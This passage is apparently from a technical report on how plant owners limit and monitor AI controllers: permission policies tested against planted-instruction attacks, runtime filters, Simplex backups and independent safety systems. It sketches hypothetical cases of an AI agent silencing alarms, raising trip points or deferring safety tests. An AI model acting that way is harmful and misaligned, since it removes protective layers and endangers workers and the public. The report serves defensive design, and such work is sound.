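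Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten kinds of agent, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced the share on ASB to zero.

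The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent, although the drop was slightly larger for a few of the other models tested. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools from the agent before it started, blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through, because it could only allow a tool completely or not at all. A version of Progent that never updated its first policy completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks than one that could extend it. These results support restricting individual tags and values, and suggest that fixing the list of permissions at the start reduces security as well as the number of tasks completed.

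Progent's benefit depends on the model. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it. Progent would also block an agent's own mistake if it fell outside the policy, but the tests covered only attacks, so they don't show how many mistakes it would stop. None of the tasks involved industrial equipment, where a wrongly refused command could itself do damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of such tools should also measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users.

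MiniScope works out the permissions for a whole plan, starting from those that online services already publish, in which a broad permission includes narrower ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose the best set for the plan, and that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether another set would be equally good. The user then approves the chosen set.

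There may be more than one "least" set of permissions for a task. In a plant, an agent could get a pump's vibration readings from the site archive, which would give it access to data on every machine, or from the pump's own PLC, which would limit it to one machine but connect it to the control network. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so an engineer has to decide which risk matters more. A tool like MiniScope also needs finely divided permissions to choose from, and many controllers don't have them.

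Training can make agents less likely to use permissions they don't need. Yang and colleagues trained models to prefer weaker tools and use stronger ones only when necessary. This substantially reduced needless use of powerful tools and largely preserved the models' general abilities. Instructions in the prompt helped less once tools began to fail. But a trained agent still has access to powerful tools, so training is better as an addition to enforced limits than as a replacement.

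### Obstacles in the plant

Controllers that accept commands from any sender are a common obstacle to least privilege, since most OT networks have neither authentication nor encryption, according to CISA and others. Newer versions of some industrial protocols can check who is sending, but installers often leave this feature off to simplify the connection or to keep old devices working. The owner can put a gateway in front of the PLC to check each sender's identity and permissions. The gateway doesn't protect against software on the PLC's side of it, so the AI has to run on the other side.

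If owners can add security to the protocol itself, the agencies generally prefer digital signatures to full encryption. A signature shows who sent a message but leaves it readable, so an expired certificate does not have to stop the process.

Shared accounts are common, partly because an operator in an emergency shouldn't have to log out a colleague before acting. The agencies accept this for existing equipment, but suggest storing shared passwords in a digital vault that changes them regularly and moving to individual accounts as the owner replaces old devices. This doesn't justify letting the AI use the shared account, since software doesn't need to take over a screen in a hurry. If a device supports only one account, the gateway can hold that password and give the AI a separate login with fewer permissions.

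Suppliers often need remote access for maintenance, and their technicians may bring AI tools with them. CISA and its co-authors recommend opening a supplier's access only for agreed maintenance periods, through a jump host that can record the session. The plant must still grant access on time, or staff will find unofficial ways round the restrictions.

Some equipment now contains AI that may need an internet connection to work. The December guide advises owners to ask whether such equipment can run on site without that connection, and to secure the right to switch off its AI features. Owners have more influence over these terms before they buy the equipment.

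Plant staff may resist least privilege because their first duty is to keep the plant running. For *Understanding Operational Technology Personnel's Mindsets and Their Effect on Cybersecurity Perceptions*, Evripidou and Watson interviewed 72 people with OT security roles at 49 companies. The interviewees described plant staff whose performance targets, and sometimes bonuses, depend on uptime, and who may share passwords or write them down to keep the process available. The study didn't interview plant staff as a group, so these are security specialists' opinions of their colleagues, although at least 45 of the 72 had considerable experience in engineering or automation.

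The staff have a point, because an access rule that locks out an operator during an emergency is dangerous. In jointly written guidance, CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts for it that are short-lived and strictly audited. Restricting an AI also affects staff less than restricting people does, because the engineer can still load control logic when the maintenance assistant loses its right to do so.

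Evripidou and Watson found that security specialists valued listening to plant staff and keeping their own demands reasonable. One specialist decided against a security measure because the company could get the same result another way. Another described a safety culture in which anyone may stop unsafe work and ask to see a permit. Permission for an AI to change two named setpoints until Friday is much like a work permit, and engineers may accept it more readily if the owner presents it as one.

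CISA and its co-authors want every change to access policy to go through the plant's formal change process, with engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews. That process is too slow for an agent whose rights change from minute to minute. Progent supports a fixed policy, written by people, whose prohibitions no task-specific rule can override. The plant could avoid this delay by sending the fixed policy through its formal review and letting software adjust the agent's rights within it.

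Too many approval requests can make approval meaningless, as with the coding agent whose users accepted 93% of its prompts. The best response is to ask less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates would have extended the agent's rights and so needed approval. At that rate, 50 updates a day would produce three approval requests.

Progent's main results assumed a user who approved every extension of the agent's permissions, and successful attacks still fell sharply. Careful human review reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1.0% to zero. Automatically refusing every extension was the safest setting that needed no human. A plant could use that setting overnight and have an engineer review the refused requests the next morning, though some tasks would be left unfinished.

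### Harm within the rights a task needs

Least privilege can't stop an AI from misusing a permission that its task requires. The energy-saving pump controller needed permission to slow the pump, and an AI that runs a factory's only boiler needs permission to change the steam pressure.

The maintenance assistant can still do harm with the two rights it has left. It might order a repair on a healthy pump, taking it out of service for a day, or tell an operator that a failing bearing is sound. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that change only what an agent writes, and the same is true of any tool that checks only commands.

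Several agents can together cause a failure even when each stays within its permissions. Suppose two pumps supply part of a town. A maintenance agent takes one out of service for an inspection, and an energy agent switches the other off because electricity is expensive that hour. Both agents need these permissions and each action is reasonable on its own, but together they stop the water. The owner could prevent this with a rule that at least one pump must always run, but that rule limits the state of the plant, not what either agent may access.

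Information can also go out of date after a right is granted and before it is used. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that a system may permit a call although the evidence behind it is stale. If the demand forecast for the town's tank stopped updating on Friday, the AI might send a setpoint on Monday that would have been right three days earlier. It would be using its own account, a permitted tag and an unexpired right, so catching the error would require a check on the age of the forecast or the value of the setpoint.

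## Bounded operation: limits enforced while the system runs

Bounded operation means running an AI system with a separate mechanism that keeps its actions and the plant within set limits. Owners can use it to catch harmful values that the AI has permission to send. The mechanism is usually a small program between the AI and the equipment that passes on, changes or refuses every command. The AI cannot edit this program, which works the same way whether a bad command comes from stale data, a vague goal or an attacker.

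Such programs differ mainly in how much they need to know about the plant. Suppose a factory's buffer tank has a floor area of 10 m² and 4.5-metre walls, and the water must stay below a limit of 4.0 metres. The level is now 3.9 metres, nothing is flowing out, and an AI controller chooses the inflow once a minute. Each cubic metre raises the level by 10 centimetres, so one more would bring the water to the limit.

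### Caps on values and rates

The simplest mechanism compares each command with fixed numbers. If inflow is capped at 0.05 m³/s and the AI's command is for 0.08, the program sends 0.05 or refuses the command. But a command within the cap can still take the tank over its limit, because a minute at 0.05 m³/s adds 3 m³ of water and raises the level from 3.9 to 4.2 metres.

A cap guarantees only that no command outside the range reaches the equipment. But it needs no level sensor or model of the tank, so it still works when those are wrong. Lowering the cap wouldn't solve the problem, because no fixed cap above zero is safe at every level. For example, a cap of 0.0167 m³/s would be just low enough at 3.9 metres but too high at 3.95.

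A cap on the rate of change can make things worse. Suppose the inflow may change by at most 0.01 m³/s per minute, and the AI starts to shut it off when it is 0.05 m³/s. The flow then has to step down through 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 m³/s, which lets in another 6 m³ and raises the level by 0.6 metres. Limiting only how fast the valve opens would be safer, but some pipes also need slow closing because a sudden stop causes a pressure surge.

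Any check that uses only the command has the same weakness as a cap. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The machine should carry out the command if its light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in, is clear, but not if the beam is blocked. The researchers gave four language models 15 commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state. A model solved a pair only if it allowed the command in the safe state and denied it in the unsafe one.

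When the models were given only the command, with or without the safety rules, none solved more than one of the 15 pairs, and the few successes were random variation between runs. One model allowed every command and another denied them all. When Taukoor and colleagues added the machine's current state, the models solved 0, 4, 11 and 13 pairs. A larger model would probably do better than these small ones when given the state, but no model can solve the pairs reliably without it. A short program that applied the rules directly solved all 15, as expected, because the same rules had defined the right answers. If an owner has written the rules down, there seems little reason to have a language model apply them.

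### Shielding

A program that knows the level can work out where each command would take the tank and refuse any that would end above 4.0 metres. At 3.9 metres, the largest inflow it allows is

(4.0 − 3.9) × 10 / 60 = 0.0167 m³/s

Predicting the level one minute ahead is enough only because the valve can shut completely a minute later. If the valve had to stay open for three minutes once opened, an inflow of 0.0167 m³/s would raise the level to 4.2 metres. The program would then have to predict the level three minutes ahead and allow only a third of that inflow.

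Shielding does this kind of planning automatically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. Engineers also supply a rough model of how the plant may respond to each action. An algorithm then finds every state from which the controller can stay safe indefinitely, even if the plant always responds in the worst way the model allows. While the AI runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

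Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The inflow is 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is 0 to 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting shield stops the AI from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres. Nobody had to work out the 93-litre limit by hand, which is an advantage in a plant where many such rules interact.

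A shield can give the AI a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the AI has chosen it. Replacement also works with an AI that has finished training and has no information about the shield. The owner can't safely remove the shield after training, because the AI may still choose some unsafe actions even if training penalised them, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out.

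The shield guarantees that the plant never breaks the written rules, and it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation under the model. This guarantee holds only if the plant starts in a safe state and never does anything the model excludes. If the inflow in the example could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow it.

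Building that model is the hard part. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model with a single command, but its test environments are small grid worlds where an agent avoids lava or an opponent. The rules of these worlds already exist as code, whereas plant engineers would have to write most of the model themselves.

### Control barrier functions

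The one-minute rule lets the AI fill the tank right up to its limit in a single step. A control barrier function makes it slow down on the way. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For the tank, h is 4.0 minus the level. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require every action to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

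where α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero.

With one-minute steps, a simple version of this rule lets the AI use at most half the remaining margin each minute. At 3.9 metres, the largest inflow is

0.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 60 = 0.0083 m³/s

The level rises to 3.95 metres, then 3.975, then about 3.988. After ten minutes, the remaining margin is a tenth of a millimetre.

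In practice the rule usually works as a filter. The filter takes the AI's commanded inflow k and sends the inflow u that minimises ½(u − k)² while satisfying the rule. A command of 0.05 m³/s becomes 0.0083, while a command of 0.005 passes unchanged. If the cap of 0.05 also applies, the barrier rule has no effect until the level reaches 3.4 metres. Filling from there to 3.99 metres takes about six minutes instead of two, so the performance loss is small and occurs only near the limit.

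Ames and colleagues prove that a controller that meets the condition keeps the plant in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the plant out, meeting the same condition brings it back. The proof assumes accurate equations for the plant, and the basic filter also assumes that the equipment can carry out any command the condition requires. The proof also treats time as continuous, so a filter that acts once a minute has to allow for a whole minute's flow, as the half-margin rule does.

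### The Simplex design

The Simplex design hands the plant to another controller instead of correcting individual commands. Sha (2001) describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller, which may be an AI, runs the plant in normal conditions. A simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers can fully check, is ready to take over. A decision module connects one of the two to the equipment. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used the design for remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics.

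The tank's simple controller might only shut the inlet valve, which takes a minute, with the flow falling steadily to zero. Before each command from the AI, the decision module calculates how high the water would rise if the command ran for a minute and the simple controller then shut the valve. An inflow of 0.05 m³/s would add 0.3 metres in the first minute and 0.15 metres while the valve closed. The simple controller therefore takes over if the AI commands that inflow when the water is above 3.55 metres. If the AI commanded only 0.01 m³/s, it could stay in control up to 3.91 metres.

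The plant stays safe, even if nobody understands the AI, as long as the simple controller can recover from every state in which it takes over and the decision module always switches to it in time. *S3A* describes a version in which the simple controller and the decision module run on a separate chip, so that malware in the main controller can't corrupt them.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a handover. The paper adds a way to retrain the AI and return control to it. That would avoid running a plant inefficiently for months after one bad command, but if the cause of that command remains, control may keep switching between the two controllers.

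Engineers can't always verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases its run-time protection for new kinds of AI on the same design, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

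### When the sensor or the model is wrong

Now suppose the factory tank's level sensor reads 0.15 metres low. The screen still shows 3.9 metres, but the true level is 4.05 metres, so the guarantee has failed before the AI sends its next command. The table shows the most each mechanism would allow at a reading of 3.9 metres.

| Mechanism | Largest inflow (m³/s) | Level after one minute, correct sensor | True level after one minute, sensor 0.15 m low |
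|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.05 | 4.20 m | 4.35 m |
| Limit on the next state | 0.0167 | 4.00 m | 4.15 m |
| Barrier rule, half the margin | 0.0083 | 3.95 m | 4.10 m |
| Simplex, valve closes in one minute | 0.0111 | 3.97 m | 4.12 m |

Under the barrier rule, the level rises more slowly, which gives an operator more time to notice. But the rule still allows some inflow until the reading approaches 4.0 metres, when the true level is 4.15. An owner can guard against this by subtracting the largest plausible sensor error from the limit. With a limit of 3.85 metres, none of the level-based rules would allow any inflow at a reading of 3.9. This reduces storage by 1.5 m³, or less than 4% of the tank's permitted volume. The lower limit doesn't help if the sensor is stuck at 3 metres, which the program can detect only by comparing the reading with another source, such as a second sensor or the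 inflow meter.

An error in the model affects the mechanisms differently. If the valve delivers 10% more water than the program expects, the limit on the next state lets the level reach 4.01 metres. Under the barrier rule, the level rises by 55% of the remaining margin each minute instead of 50%, but it still never reaches the limit. It would do so only if the valve delivered at least twice the expected flow. The slower approach to the limit therefore also protects against errors in the model, though not against a sensor that reads low.

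### When no safe action exists

Sometimes every available command leads to a violation. If the tank's inlet valve leaks 0.001 m³/s when shut, the level rises by 6 millimetres a minute whatever command the program sends. If the level is already 4.05 metres and the sensor is correct, the barrier rule requires the level to fall by 2.5 centimetres in the next minute, but it can't fall with no outlet open.

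The owner has to decide in advance what the system does when it has no safe action. Repeating the last accepted command is easy to program but dangerous if that command was to keep filling a tank. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an AI that ran the cooling of two commercial buildings and handed control back to the ordinary controller in this situation. This is better than sending nothing, but the ordinary controller can't stop a leak either. Plants where such a case could injure someone need a separate shutdown system.

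A shield is designed to avoid such dead ends by keeping the plant in states from which a safe action is always available. This works only while the plant behaves as modelled, and the model may leave out faults such as a leaking valve.

### Tests around language models

A language model lacks the built-in guarantees of a conventional predictive controller, so researchers use a filter outside the model to provide them. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier functions as the core mechanism for adjusting a language model's commands before they reach the equipment. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions beyond simulation, on the VISTA F-16 jet.

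The most detailed recent test used a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choose purity targets for both products every five minutes, while a conventional controller ran the column. Before each new target took effect, a program copied the simulated plant, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If the copy broke any of them, the program blocked the target and used the last accepted one.

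At one difficult operating point, the language model abandoned its goal in six of ten runs without the checking program. When the purity drifted, the model adopted the drifted value as its new target. The program cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49, compared with about 0.38 for a conventional predictive controller without a language model. It limited the drift but didn't prevent it, because it accepted early steps that each looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time it began blocking steps, the last accepted target had drifted too. In one run, it blocked the model's attempt to return to the correct target because the necessary change in flow wasn't feasible.

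Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs by making the goal clearer. When the goal was unclear, the program limited the damage. An owner would want both measures, because nobody can be sure that a prompt includes every line it needs.

The program also blocked a lot of harmless behaviour. One product's target purity and upper safety limit were both 99%, so each time ordinary control overshot the target, always by less than a tenth of a percentage point, it counted as a violation. These overshoots caused 534 of the program's 590 interventions. At one operating point where the plant itself ran well, the program ended all 50 runs at the first step.

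Under normal operating conditions, the program didn't make control less accurate in any of the five scenarios, but in three of them it blocked 110 of 120 proposals, so the language model was barely controlling the plant. Rosenthal also tested the model without the program. Its error was about ten times the predictive controller's when holding the column steady, but about a third of the controller's when reaching a new target far from normal conditions. This suggests using a language model for the second task and conventional control for the first.

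These results probably overstate how well the checking program works, because its copy of the plant behaved exactly like the plant, whereas a copy of a real column would have errors.

Simulation can also miss dangers in code that responds to measurements. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes control code for a laboratory apparatus that traps charged atoms. A filter inspects each script and then runs it in a simulator before letting it reach the hardware. But the simulator uses one fixed result for each measurement, so if a different result sends the code down another path, that path runs untested. A plant procedure that opens a vent only when the pressure is high would have the same problem if the simulated pressure were always normal.

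Filters can check control performance and stability as well as safety limits. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025), a language model proposes new settings for a machine that processes long sheets of material. Before a change is applied, a filter simulates it to check that it stays within the operating limits, including a limit on how abruptly the torque may change. The filter also rejects changes that stay within the limits but make control worse, and checks that the machine stays stable if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

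### Google's data centres

By August 2018, Google had given an AI direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Operators had previously entered the AI's recommendations by hand, which they found too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the new system. Every five minutes, the AI, which ran in the cloud, read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one expected to use the least energy within a set of limits. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

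That double check was one of eight safeguards. The AI discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. The system continuously monitored the limits and the cloud connection, and switched to a neutral state if the AI broke a limit. Conventional rules served as a backup, and control was transferred gradually to avoid disturbing the plant. Operators could override the AI or switch it off at any time. The arrangement resembles caps combined with a Simplex design, though Gamble and Gao don't describe a formal proof.

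Compared with past performance, cooling efficiency was 12% better at launch and about 30% better after nine months. This comparison can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of weather or other changes. Google deliberately kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range later.

In 2022, Luo and colleagues described their own algorithm as similar to the one that controlled cooling in Google's data centres, but neither account shows whether Google's system still runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive.

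### Later trials in commercial buildings

The trials with Trane at a university and a commercial building provide better evidence of savings. The AI and the ordinary controller alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI's savings of about 9% and 13% were measured against a controller that engineers had tuned beforehand, so the gain over a typical plant might have been larger.

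The building's management system could change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment. The AI kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, at about the same rate as the ordinary controller. It saved less in hot weather and when cooling demand was high, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves little to optimise. Limits may matter most in those conditions. The trials ended after three months, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats them as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

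### A chemical plant in Japan

The longest run is at a butadiene plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Butadiene is an ingredient of synthetic rubber. In one distillation column, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional controllers had not done this well. ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, and Yokogawa, a control-equipment company, trained an AI on a simulator to set both valves directly.

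Before the AI moved from the simulator to controlling the valves, operators spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the accepted ones by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The AI then ran the column by itself for 35 days from 17 January 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced the run as a world first. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS Materials officially adopted the AI in March 2023 after almost a year of field testing.

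Fixed rules limit what the AI may do, and the plant's alarms and interlocks work as before. Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a 2026 conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the system keeps the level within 5% of its target and that the staff hope to reach 2%. During the first 35 days, nervous operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could switch the AI off, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

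The AI is still in routine use. Sakura said it had run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. It has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These claims come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article, but a customer would have little reason to keep a troublesome controller for four years.

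The Google and ENEOS accounts don't report how often the limits blocked or changed a command. If this almost never happened, the good results mainly reflect a well-trained AI with a narrow job, but if it happened every day, the limits were essential. Owners could settle this by publishing the number of blocked commands with their results, as *Narrow and Deep* did for the air-handling plant.

### Proving that the enforcement program works

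A bug in the enforcement program could let every bad command through. But the program may be only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can aim for a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code always has a stated property. Such proofs have historically taken experts years, which is why few projects attempted them.

AI has made formal proofs about software easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that certain test programs built from these libraries finish without a crash or a memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and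 assume a model of one type of processor and operating system.

None of this software was written for industrial control, but a filter for a tank is much simpler than most libraries, so proving it correct has probably become easier too. Proving that the filter never crashes would be useful, since a crash may leave the valve at its last setting. An owner would also want a proof of what the filter does, for example that it never sends an inflow setting that would use more than half the remaining margin.

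Someone still has to state that property correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the tank example supports their argument. A filter proven to follow the half-margin rule for every reading it receives could still overfill a tank whose sensor reads 0.15 metres low. To rule that out, the engineers would have to include the largest possible sensor error in the specification and check that figure against the real sensor.

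## Safety systems that the AI cannot change

Even a filter with proven code depends on its sensor, so hazardous plants often also have a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own sensors, logic and valves. The SIS protects against an AI's mistakes only if the AI can't alter it.

### How an SIS differs from ordinary control

Ordinary control continuously keeps a process near its setpoint. A safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only when a reading crosses a danger limit, called the trip point, and then shuts down, or "trips", all or part of the process. *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) gives the example of a vessel built for pressures up to 5 bar. The ordinary controller keeps the pressure near 3 bar. An alarm alerts the operator at 3.5 bar, the SIS closes a shut-off valve at 3.75 bar, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 4 bar.

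A fault in ordinary control usually shows up quickly because the process drifts. But a shut-off valve that has not moved for a year may have seized without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore grade an SIS by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it doesn't work when the process needs it. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, gives a simple approximation:

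PFD = λ × T / 2

Here λ is the number of dangerous hidden failures a year and T is the number of years between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests. If a valve has 0.02 such failures a year and staff test it yearly, its PFD is 0.01. If they test it only every five years, its PFD rises to 0.05.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main standards. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both use four safety integrity levels (SILs).

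| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so a very reliable logic unit can't make up for a valve that sticks. Designers should avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably can, because SIL 4 performance is hard to achieve and maintain.

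That advice and the requirements described below come from the first edition of IEC 61511, published in 2003 and reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009). The current edition of the standard's main part dates from 2016, with a 2017 amendment, according to IEC (2026). An owner needs the newer text to comply, because security and bypasses are among the subjects that changed, as IEC's *Functional safety* (2020) shows.

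### Why independence matters

The alarm, the SIS and the relief valve are layers of protection. To estimate how often an accident will happen, engineers multiply the rate at which dangerous events begin by the probability that each layer fails.

Suppose a vessel has an alarm and an SIS but no relief valve. A dangerous event begins 0.1 times a year, the alarm with operator response fails one time in 10, and the SIS fails one time in 100. The expected number of accidents is

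0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years.

The first figure is a common assumption for a conventional controller. Under IEC 61511, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system has fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is about 0.09 a year. An AI controller with a short operating record could well have a higher rate of dangerous failures.

As with the earlier formula for expected harm, multiplying is correct only if the factors are independent. Goteti compares this to tossing a coin and rolling a die. The chance of getting heads and a four is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, because the coin has no effect on the die. For the vessel, the formula that always holds is

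accidents = dangerous events × P(alarm fails, given the event) × P(SIS fails, given the event and the alarm's failure)

An engineer can use 0.1 and 0.01 for these probabilities only if whatever started the event doesn't also make the layers more likely to fail.

An AI with broad access breaks that condition. For example, an agent might misdiagnose a high pressure reading as a sensor fault. It might then let in more gas to correct the pressure, silence the alarm as false and raise the trip point to prevent an unnecessary shutdown. One mistake would start the event and remove both layers. The table shows the worst case for each kind of access, in which the AI disables every layer it can whenever it starts a dangerous event.

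| What the AI can change | Alarm fails | SIS fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The alarm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The trip point | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With access to both, the AI could cause an accident every ten years instead of every 10,000, a thousandfold increase. Even rare misuse matters. If the AI disabled both layers in only 1% of the dangerous events it started, the rate would be

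0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.0011 a year

which is 11 times the original rate. An owner therefore can't justify this access by pointing out that the AI seldom misuses it.

Adding a relief valve that fails one time in 100 would reduce the worst case from 0.1 to 0.001 accidents a year, because no computer account can change the valve's mechanical spring. But a relief valve has a limited capacity, as the explosion at Moerdijk showed.

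Analysts can claim much less risk reduction for limits that run in the ordinary control system than for a safety instrumented system (SIS). IEC 61511 allows them to claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for ordinary control used as a layer of protection, unless engineers have built it to the safety standard. If the fault that starts the event is in the same controller as the limits, analysts may be unable to claim any risk reduction for them.

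### What the AI must not be able to write to

The AI should have no write access to the SIS, its bypasses, the alarms that count as layers of protection, or the engineering station. A bypass disables part of the SIS so that technicians can test or repair it without shutting down the plant. The engineering station is the computer technicians use to change the SIS logic and trip points.

IEC 61511 already restricts most of the ways people can change a safety instrumented system (SIS). Bypass switches need a key lock or password. The operator's screen must not allow changes to the safety program, and the engineering interface needs its own access protection. Owners may also have to disconnect that interface while the SIS is running normally. Sensors with adjustable settings must be write-protected against accidental remote changes, unless a safety review has approved remote writing. An AI that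 runs under an engineer's account could get past many of these barriers.

Read access is less of a problem. The standard lets an SIS exchange operating information with the ordinary control system if this doesn't compromise safety, so an AI could use the SIS's readings and status to look for early signs of trouble. A data diode would be enough for this.

Some plants let operators select a bypass in the ordinary control system, which then sends the selection to the safety instrumented system (SIS). IEC 61511 warns that the ordinary control system becomes safety-related if its failures could stop the SIS from working. By the same reasoning, an AI that can select the bypass becomes part of the safety system and has to meet the same requirements. Few AI systems could meet them, so it is simpler to remove the AI's permission to select the bypass.

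European machinery rules are moving in a similar direction. *Converging Safety and Security* (2026) explains that the EU Machinery Regulation requires that connections to machinery, especially remote ones, do not create hazardous situations. A draft standard, prEN 50742, sets out measures to protect safety data and control functions from corruption.

### Indirect routes

An AI can weaken an SIS without an account on it. The most familiar way is through a shared sensor, which can give the same wrong reading to the SIS, the AI and the alarm. If such a sensor starts to read low 0.02 times a year, and the AI raises the pressure each time, there could be 0.02 accidents a year, 200 times the rate calculated for independent layers. IEC 61511 allows ordinary control to share a device with the SIS in such cases only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

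In plants that make products in batches, the SIS may use different trip points for different recipes. An AI that selects the recipe then also selects the trip point, even though its permissions cover only production planning. The SIS should check the recipe against a source that the AI can't change.

The AI may also affect the operator, who is part of the alarm layer. Chambers, who reviewed such analyses at the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says HSE would not accept credit for an operator who relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm. An operator who learns about the plant mainly from an AI's summaries has the same problem. HSE also rejects the credit if the operator has other demands on their time.

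False alarms add to those demands. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. Goteti puts the failure probability of a trained operator at 0.01 to 0.1 without stress and 0.5 to 1 under stress. If an AI's false alarms raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 in the vessel example, accidents would be five times as frequent, even though the AI had not changed the alarm system.

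Maintenance scheduling is easy to overlook. An AI with permission to reschedule work orders could postpone the yearly test of a shut-off valve because the valve has never caused trouble. Doubling the interval between tests would double the valve's probability of failure on demand. The owner should therefore exclude safety tests from the work the AI can reschedule.

An AI can also cause the safety instrumented system (SIS) to be needed more often. The safety specification includes an assumed rate of dangerous events. If an optimiser saves money by running the vessel just below its trip point, and this raises the actual rate from the assumed 0.1 a year to 1, accidents become ten times as frequent. The AI needs only its ordinary permission to change the setpoint to do this, so the remedy is a tighter operating limit.

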